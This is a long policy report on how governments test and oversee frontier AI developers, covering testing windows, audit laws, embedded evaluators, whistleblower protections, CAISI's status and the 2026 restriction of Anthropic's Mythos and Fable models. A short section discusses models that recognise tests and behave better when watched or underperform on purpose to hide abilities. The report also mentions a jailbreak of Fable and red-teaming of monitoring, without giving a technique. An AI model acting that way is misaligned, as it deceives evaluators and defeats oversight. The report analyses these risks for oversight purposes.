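Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, but probably too short to build new ones. Timing three experts on each of AISI's six longest tasks would take at least 144 hours of skilled work, not including analysis. Officials therefore have to prepare tests before they see a model, and may have little time to investigate unexpected abilities. An earlier draft of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days. The final version sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a company could offer much less time unless the unpublished framework requires more.

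Developers object to long delays because they lose sales and competitors may catch up. Testing could instead continue after release, as CAISI's agreements allow. This would have helped with Mythos Preview, whose newer checkpoint did much better only a month later. But later testing can't undo the release of an open-weight model, because people will already have copies.

A test stops being informative once the best models pass it almost every time. Even with a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI still uses the limit because scores without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models over the years, but the results understate what the newest ones can do.

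AISI is building harder ranges with active monitoring and defences that respond during the attack. These should reflect real-world risk better and leave room for scores to rise. But Cooling Tower went from unsolved to solved in about a month, so a government cannot assume a new range will stay difficult for long.

### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or do badly on purpose to hide an ability.

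Whether a model knows it is being tested affects some results more than others. If a model takes over a simulated network, it has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. If it fails, testers may not know whether it was unable or unwilling. Good behaviour is even harder to interpret, because a model that follows its instructions during a test might not do so when it believes nobody is checking. A government should therefore trust evidence that a model can do something dangerous more than evidence that it can't or won't.

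Testers can make simulations more realistic and compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in real use. Developers hold those records, so testers would need access to them as well as to the model.

### Dependence on company goodwill

CAISI and AISI test models with the developers' permission. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI has no permanent basis in law. AISI has said it does not want to impose requirements on developers. Under these arrangements, a company can delay access or stop taking part, and it has some control over which version the government sees. An institute might also soften a critical report to avoid losing access to the next model, although AISI has published results that could embarrass a developer. The European Commission has the legal power to obtain access to models, which puts it in a stronger position, at least in theory.

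Voluntary testing doesn't require new legislation. CAISI renegotiated two agreements and signed three more without waiting for Congress, and NIST says it wrote them to be flexible as AI advances. Companies also benefit, because government testers may know about threats that the companies don't, and outsiders find a government test more convincing than a company's own. OpenAI has called for a stronger CAISI. But a company can refuse a voluntary test, and it has the strongest reason to refuse when it expects a damaging result, which is when the government most needs the test.

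### Models used before governments test them

Pre-deployment tests usually come shortly before release. Even with 30 days' access, a government can't prevent harm from a company's earlier internal use of a model, such as Anthropic's use of Mythos.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged this problem in October 2026 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. AISI plans to work with developers on better practices, which could later become formal standards.

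Some government testing already happens earlier. CAISI has evaluated models that remained unreleased, and the White House framework lets developers ask about models still under development. But if a company intends to keep a model for its own use, the 30-day period before release never begins. Governments could instead ask for access before a developer first lets a model write code for its successor or work unsupervised on important internal systems. The developer would have to notify them in advance, and the confidential summaries that the American states require need not include this notice.

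## How company claims are checked: audits, inspections and whistleblowers

A government test can show what a model is able to do, but not whether the developer reviewed the risks before using it or told officials the truth. To find that out, someone has to examine the company. A government can arrange this by requiring the company to hire an auditor, relying on evaluators who work inside it, compelling it to provide documents and access, or protecting employees who report what they have seen.

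### What an auditor examines

An independent audit checks whether a developer follows its safety framework or the law. Illinois will be the first US state to require one. SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the California and New York laws by making large developers hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the state's Senate by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

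The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and whether its internal controls work, reports any material deviations and recommends improvements. McDermott adds that the auditor must be independent and can't accept a fee that depends on the findings. The audits must also follow accepted auditing standards, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, but few exist for AI so far.

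Suppose a company promises in its framework that a safety committee will review every substantial change to a model before staff start using it. An auditor would ask for a list of the changes, choose a sample, and compare the committee's minutes with the dates on which staff got access. If the company made 200 changes in a year and skipped the review for four of them, an auditor who picked 20 at random would have a 35% chance of finding at least one of them, and an auditor who picked 60 would have a 76% chance. The auditor could do better by concentrating on the riskiest changes, but the company might have left one of those off the list.

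A company can also pass an audit and still be unsafe if the audit only checks compliance with a weak safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues that such reviews can make companies keep their promises more often and reassure people inside and outside them, but that they also cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation. The paper sets out minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options for who does the review, what evidence reviewers see and how much they publish.

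*Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 paper cited earlier, says auditors should also judge a company's practices against outside standards. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An annual audit like Illinois's seems closer to the lowest level.

### Who may be an auditor

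California has passed two laws about auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire one. Governor Newsom approved both in September 2026.

| Law | Must a large developer hire an auditor? | How the state vets auditors | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | The official summary lists no register or licence | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Designates auditors that show expertise and independence | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
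| California AB 1405 | No | Requires auditors to register, without testing their skill | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations". The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating them, covering their technical staff, their methods for assessing risk and their independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also write procedures for suspending a designation, for example over a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

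An earlier version of the bill would have given companies more reason to use these organisations. If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This presumption would also have encouraged companies to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive.

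AB 1405 covers anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under the statute, auditors provide their contact details, qualifications, audit methods and a description of up to 500 words (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state will publish this information with a statement that it does not endorse the auditors.

AB 1405's rules on auditors' conduct are stricter. Auditors may not audit their own work, or assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Their report must describe any material gaps in the evidence they saw, so a company that withholds files can't easily get a clean report. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the bill doesn't require either to publish it or send it to the state. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

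The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of the law as premature. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told a committee that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust. The final law says auditors must follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, which only partly addresses her concern. SB 813's working groups are supposed to help identify standards. If they finish on time, auditors will have standards to follow before they have to register.

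AB 1405 might not apply to Illinois audits of Californian companies, because it does not affect audits required by other statutes that were already operating. Illinois audits begin a year before California's register becomes compulsory.

### Whether paid auditors serve their clients

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Illinois and SB 813 both forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who writes a harsh report may still lose next year's contract. This risk is greater in AI because there are so few large clients. A specialist firm with six clients would lose a sixth of its customers if one left over a harsh report.

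The office of AB 1405's author compared AI audits to the financial audits that reduce risk in capital markets, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The history of financial auditing also supports the critics. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and it approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, required an independent board committee to choose the auditor, and created a public body to inspect audit firms.

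Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board concluded that the audit firm had too little evidence for its opinion in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% the year before. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Without inspections, investors would have known about few of these failures.

California has adopted only some of these protections. Its agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint but has no duty to inspect audits routinely. Under AB 1405, an individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit, but can start work there the day after the audit ends. An earlier draft would have imposed a 12-month wait. In financial auditing, a firm generally can't audit a company for a year if a member of its audit team leaves to become the company's chief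 financial officer.

The best direct evidence on this objection comes from a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

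The experiment suggests that the objection is right about auditors whom companies choose and pay, but that a government can do much to fix the problem without abandoning audits. A state could choose each developer's auditor from a list of designated firms, collect the fees from the developers, and pay another firm to repeat part of the work. New York already charges registered developers for the cost of its AI office, so a levy would have a precedent. The comparison is limited because the Gujarat reforms came as a package, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed, and because a chimney's emissions can be measured again, whereas two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company has "substantially" followed a vague framework.

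Finding enough auditors may be harder than paying them properly. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The later jobs of people who worked on the report show how small the field is. One contributor has moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires.

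### The White House Accord

The US federal government has so far relied on companies to arrange their own audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company commits to four layers of control:

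1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they access other systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and has problems fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the auditor's reports.

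Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the Accord is voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it can't be enforced in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", and that the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the Accord leaves the companies to police themselves.

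On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
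| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

An auditor hired on December 31 would have a month before the committee met, so the first meetings will probably cover plans more than findings.

The board committee resembles the one that Sarbanes–Oxley requires, and it could stop managers from suppressing a bad report. Its independence depends on who elects the board. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. The four layers don't include sending the auditor's report to the government or the public, so a committee could keep a damning one private. The Accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. If Congress did that, it could also require that the government receive the reports.

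### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit may not report a lapse until many months after it happens. An embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside the company, can follow a model while staff are developing and using it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

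Embedding evaluators in companies could help most with internal deployment, which reports published at a model's release cover too late. An evaluator might see that a model had started writing its successor's code, ask which safety tests came first, and read the logs the same day. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and exposed weaknesses that the company could then fix, which gives some idea of what such access can achieve.

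The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants. The law gives them the same immediate access as regular plant employees, and the NRC moves them after a few years so that they don't get too close to the people they inspect. Evaluators who work with an AI company under a voluntary pledge get only the access that the company grants and can withdraw.

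Even inspectors with legal powers can miss a great deal. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades by its London office, although dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. A US Senate investigation found that the bank had left data on the trades out of its regular reports to the examiners. An inspector embedded in an AI company could miss problems in the same way if staff chose which logs to show.

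The terms of access therefore matter more than where the evaluator is based. The agreement should state which models, records and staff evaluators can reach without asking permission each time, who pays them, and whether they can publish a finding that the company dislikes. It should also let them tell a government if the company restricts their access or sends them away. Otherwise, officials might not learn that a check had stopped until long afterwards. Companies have good reasons to control publication, since evaluators may see trade secrets or flaws that attackers could exploit, but those reasons apply less to a confidential warning to a regulator.

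### Compulsory powers

Auditors and embedded evaluators see what a contract or a narrow audit law lets them see. A regulator with compulsory powers can ask for more, and can punish a refusal. The European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose models since August 2026, and uses the AI Office to exercise them. Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act set out three stages:

1. **Information.** The Commission can order a developer to supply documents and answer questions. It has to explain why it wants them and set a deadline.
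2. **Evaluation.** If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Act's scientific panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model. It can appoint outside experts to help and demand technical access, including to source code.
3. **Measures.** The Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

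A developer that ignores a request for information or refuses access for an evaluation faces the same maximum fine as one that supplies misleading information. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. This may resolve the problem faster than a formal order, but it also gives the company a chance to delay.

These are the strongest powers any government has under the laws described here, but they have gaps. A developer's duties mostly begin when it puts a model on the European market, so the AI Office may struggle to examine a model that a company in California uses only internally. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Officials also need to know enough to ask the right question. A request for all safety tests on a model will not uncover a test the company decided not to run. By the start of December 2026,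 the powers had existed for only four months, too briefly to know whether the Commission would restrict an important model over a company's objections.

The United States has no equivalent for frontier models, but older consumer law gives it some authority over their developers. On 30 September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

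The FTC enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and can issue binding demands for documents and testimony. If a company falsely told customers that it had tested a model for dangerous abilities, the FTC could treat that as deception. This could also give the White House Accord some force, because a company that publicly promises an outside audit and never gets one may have misled its customers.

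The FTC's power depends on what companies say and whom they harm, so a developer that makes few promises and doesn't release its best model is less exposed to it. The FTC can't impose a fine in most first cases of deception, but it can obtain an order that carries penalties if the company later breaks it. It also usually keeps its investigations confidential, so state offices checking the same companies may learn nothing from an investigation until the FTC brings a case or closes the investigation.

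### Employees who report

Employees often know which documents a regulator should ask for. In the example of the 200 changes, an engineer who knew about the four skipped reviews could point an auditor to them. But employees who speak up risk their jobs and sometimes much of their wealth. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

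SB 53 forbids frontier developers in California from punishing or silencing certain employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

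The act protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a sales engineer who came across evidence of such a risk might not, and contractors are not covered.

The Medicare breach shows another limit. An OpenAI employee who knew about it in August and wanted to alert officials might have had trouble relying on SB 53, because the act probably didn't require the breach to be reported and the breach was far from a catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law might have helped if the employee reasonably believed that the breach was illegal under another law. That is a lot for an engineer to work out before calling the attorney general.

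Illinois will have similar protections from January 2027. According to LegiScan, these include internal reporting processes for covered employees and an amendment to the state's Whistleblower Act that will forbid retaliation against people who report violations in good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the internal reporting duties as stronger than those in the other two states. AB 1405 also protects the auditors' own staff, who can report a breach of its rules to the attorney general or the labour commissioner. This could deter an audit firm from softening its findings to keep a client.

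European rules protect more people. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, and it applies to contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can go to the authorities without telling the company first, and if the company then punishes them, it has to prove that it had another reason. The AI Office opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. But the directive protects people who report breaches of law, so it may not cover someone who reports a dangerous practice that the AI Act allows. And most staff at frontier developers work in the United States, where European protection may be of little use against an American employer.

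Employees who report a company may be mistaken, hold a grudge, or have seen only part of a project, so a regulator should treat their reports as a reason to ask for particular records, not as proof. A regulator that cannot demand those records may be unable to take the matter further.

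## Where the monitoring body sits in government

Testers, auditors, developers and employees produce findings, and some office has to receive them, judge them and get someone to act. A legislature can create that office by statute, which makes it harder to abolish and can give it the power to demand information. A minister can set up a unit much faster without legislation, but a later minister can close it just as easily. The parent department also matters, because it controls the office's budget and hiring and has its own aims. Commerce departments, for example, mainly promote growth, while security agencies are used to working in secret.

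Governments also have to decide what to pay specialists who could work for a developer, whether staff may see secret intelligence, and whether the office must publish its findings. They need to specify who receives the office's warnings, how soon that person must respond, and what they can do about them.

### Three offices compared

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | The European Commission's digital policy department |
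| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | EU AI Act |
| Yearly budget | About $80–90 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
| Power to compel developers | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Secret intelligence | Close ties to the intelligence agency GCHQ | Some classified testing, and work with security agencies | Depends on what member states share |
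| Publication | Regular, by choice | Paused in June 2026 | The Commission must list the models that pose systemic risk |
| Who acts on findings | Ministers and other agencies, if persuaded | Senior officials, case by case | The Commission, in stages set by law |

Reports of CAISI's budget differ because some include a temporary loan. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriates, and puts this at about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026, which includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is receiving from the Technology Modernization Fund over two years, and says AISI has almost six times as much. The two ratios imply an AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. When the loan runs out, CAISI's budget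 will return to $10 million unless Congress provides more.

If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, $15 million pays for 60 people and leaves nothing for computing. Ordinary US federal salaries stop just below $200,000, and frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that. CAISI has still attracted some strong people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But a small budget can make a tester dependent on the companies it tests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, along with staff to work beside the testers.

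The European office has the strongest legal basis, but its staff also work on research funding and industrial policy, so only some of them supervise frontier models. AISI has no legal powers and relies on its connections. For example, an interim director had previously been GCHQ's chief AI officer.

### CAISI in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the name, and continued its testing work.

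CAISI's leadership has been unstable since then. In April 2026, the White House removed the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that observers attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director.

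CAISI also became less visible. In May, the Commerce Department removed details of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from the little-known tracker The Standing, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who paused CAISI's publications in June. The Standing is a weaker source than the newspaper that reported the pause.

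In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration could make all these changes without a vote in Congress, because no statute sets out how CAISI chooses its director, whom it reports to or what it publishes.

### How the government blocked Mythos and Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos to only a small group of American firms because of the model's hacking abilities. The firms were to use it to find and fix flaws in their software. The administration later approved a list of 111 more organisations. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic then added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a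 telecoms company when the government asked. By early June, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Mythos 5 went to selected partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day and said he was worried about every developer's models.

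The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei at President Trump's direction. Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm, required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had taken both models offline for everyone. According to Axios, Lutnick told Amodei that this was the goal.

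The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the jailbreak had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had seen no written evidence from the government, and the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail.

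In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official accuses Anthropic of releasing Fable despite knowing it could be jailbroken, while Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the model before its release. If Anthropic is right, one part of the government approved Fable and another blocked it three days after its release.

The legal basis was uncertain too. The letter relied on a power over emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had long told companies that using software remotely did not count as exporting it, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority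 plausible but criticised the letter for setting no standard. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the letter.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and meetings with several agencies went on for more than two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

### What CAISI's tests contributed

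CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Chris Fall, CAISI's head at the time, was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence, citing a Politico report that names seven officials in the early discussions, none from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic on the Monday three days after the letter. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among Bessent, Sacks, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

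The testers mattered more once officials had to decide when to lift the controls. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, so the company made more. Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

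Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have one gap that needs closing. Nobody outside the government can check, because CAISI had stopped publishing. The public learned of CAISI's findings only from the company it was testing and an unnamed official.

CAISI could have helped most by finding out, before the letter was sent, whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't already get. Its staff could have run the tasks from Amazon's report on both Fable and other available models, then compared the results. Anthropic says it did this, and that all eight of the other models it tested, including some much weaker than Fable, produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. If CAISI had confirmed that result, a ban on Anthropic's models alone would have been hard to justify based on Amazon's report. If it had found that the jailbreak also unlocked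 more dangerous abilities, the government would have had a better case.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were restricted, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from Cairncross's office and the White House science office. OpenAI agreed to start with about 20 partners, and the government approved each customer individually, according to Quartz (2026).

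CAISI then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had cleared a wide release, and OpenAI released the model widely two days later. A White House official disputed the source's description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

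So the testing may have improved the model, and CAISI had a clearer role here than in the ban on Fable. But the White House had asked for the delay before that testing was done, and denied that the result was a decision. A company unhappy with such a process has nothing to appeal. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* calls the new arrangement an "ad hoc licensing regime".

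CAISI had skilled staff and access to the models in both cases, but no law required anyone to ask for its findings or respond to them. AISI has no such law either, but it seems to have had more effect. Transformer notes that the companies' safety reports on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence, because companies choose what to publish and CAISI may report its findings in confidence.

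### A route from finding to decision

Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observes that the government had shown it could stop a model without settling who should decide, what evidence should trigger action, or how the public would know that a decision was justified. A short written procedure could answer all three questions. For a flaw like the one Amazon found, it might work as follows:

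1. Whoever finds the flaw reports it to CAISI, which tells the developer the same day.
2. Within two days, CAISI tries the technique on the model and on others already available.
3. CAISI sends its finding to one named official with the legal power to restrict a model. The developer can reply.
4. The official decides by a fixed deadline and gives written reasons, which the government publishes once it is safe to do so.
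5. Any restriction ends after two weeks unless the official renews it on new evidence.

If attackers were already using the flaw, the official could restrict the model at once and ask for the test afterwards. For the second step, CAISI could adapt a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Developers benefit from low scores, so CAISI would need to do the scoring itself.

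Regular testing would also leave fewer decisions to the days around a release. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told Axios that the government should regularly assess the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, because even an unreleased model can leak, or staff can misuse it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate AI policy across the federal government. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge and named three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office (LBC, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super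 Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force reports to Trump and Wiles.

Clayton said the Force had 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the federal government should play. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The Force will also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to improve its response under existing law.

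The Force could solve some of CAISI's problems. Clayton can bring in secret intelligence, Kupor could help agencies recruit specialists, and Wiles gives it direct access to the president. But none of the six named members comes from the Commerce Department, where the government's main testing staff work. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force also has no statutory authority. It therefore can't make a developer report anything unless one of its members' agencies already has that power.

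The Force's two aims, helping to keep the United States ahead in AI and assessing the risks, may also conflict. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". A group with that priority would not welcome a finding that supported delaying an American model. The Force's report will be more useful if it identifies which office receives incident reports and test results, and who must act on them.

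### Bills to give CAISI a legal basis

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in the last week of June 2026, is one of two proposals in Congress that would make CAISI harder to sideline. It would write CAISI's present role into law and raise its funding to $20 million a year, the most that House rules allowed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that this would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, slightly better. A legal basis might also help CAISI recruit, since specialists could be more confident their jobs would last. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers.

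The Great American AI Act would go further. This draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee the organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Even $100 million would only bring CAISI slightly above AISI's budget, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. A dispute over the draft's preemption of state law badly damaged its chances, so the sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

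Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department. The Department of Energy has national laboratories, supercomputers and long experience handling nuclear secrets. The Pentagon knows about military uses of AI, and the State Department could connect testing with diplomacy. Moving CAISI to any of them would take it out of the Department of Commerce, whose main purpose is economic growth. But the move would take time and might drive away staff, and a security department would probably publish less.

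None of these changes would by itself have altered what happened in June. Even with $100 million and a statutory basis for CAISI, Lutnick could still have sent his letter without consulting it. To prevent that, the law would have to require the official who restricts a model to obtain CAISI's finding and respond to it.

### Influence and independence

Supporters argue that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps more money. The June decisions lend their argument some support, since an independent office can't protect anyone if nobody consults it. People who could reach the president decided what happened to Mythos and Fable, and CAISI's head wasn't among those named.

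Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. CAISI's history supports this concern, since the White House removed one director within days and the centre stopped publishing after officials told it to. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also objected to leaving model safety to national security officials, who work in secret and may give less weight to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

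AISI's example suggests that a testing body can influence government without keeping its findings secret. Its chief technology officer advises the Prime Minister, and it still publishes results on named companies' models. This arrangement depends on ministers' goodwill, however, and a new government could end it. A statute could fix a publication schedule, so that officials who wanted to withhold a report would have to do so openly.

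The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been more independent of the executive. Congress created it within the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1975. It investigates accidents and cannot regulate anyone, but the transportation secretary must respond in writing to each of its recommendations within 90 days. An AI testing body could have a similar right to a written response, with a much shorter deadline. But statutory independence offers only limited protection from a determined president. In 2025, Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chair before the vice-chair's term ended.

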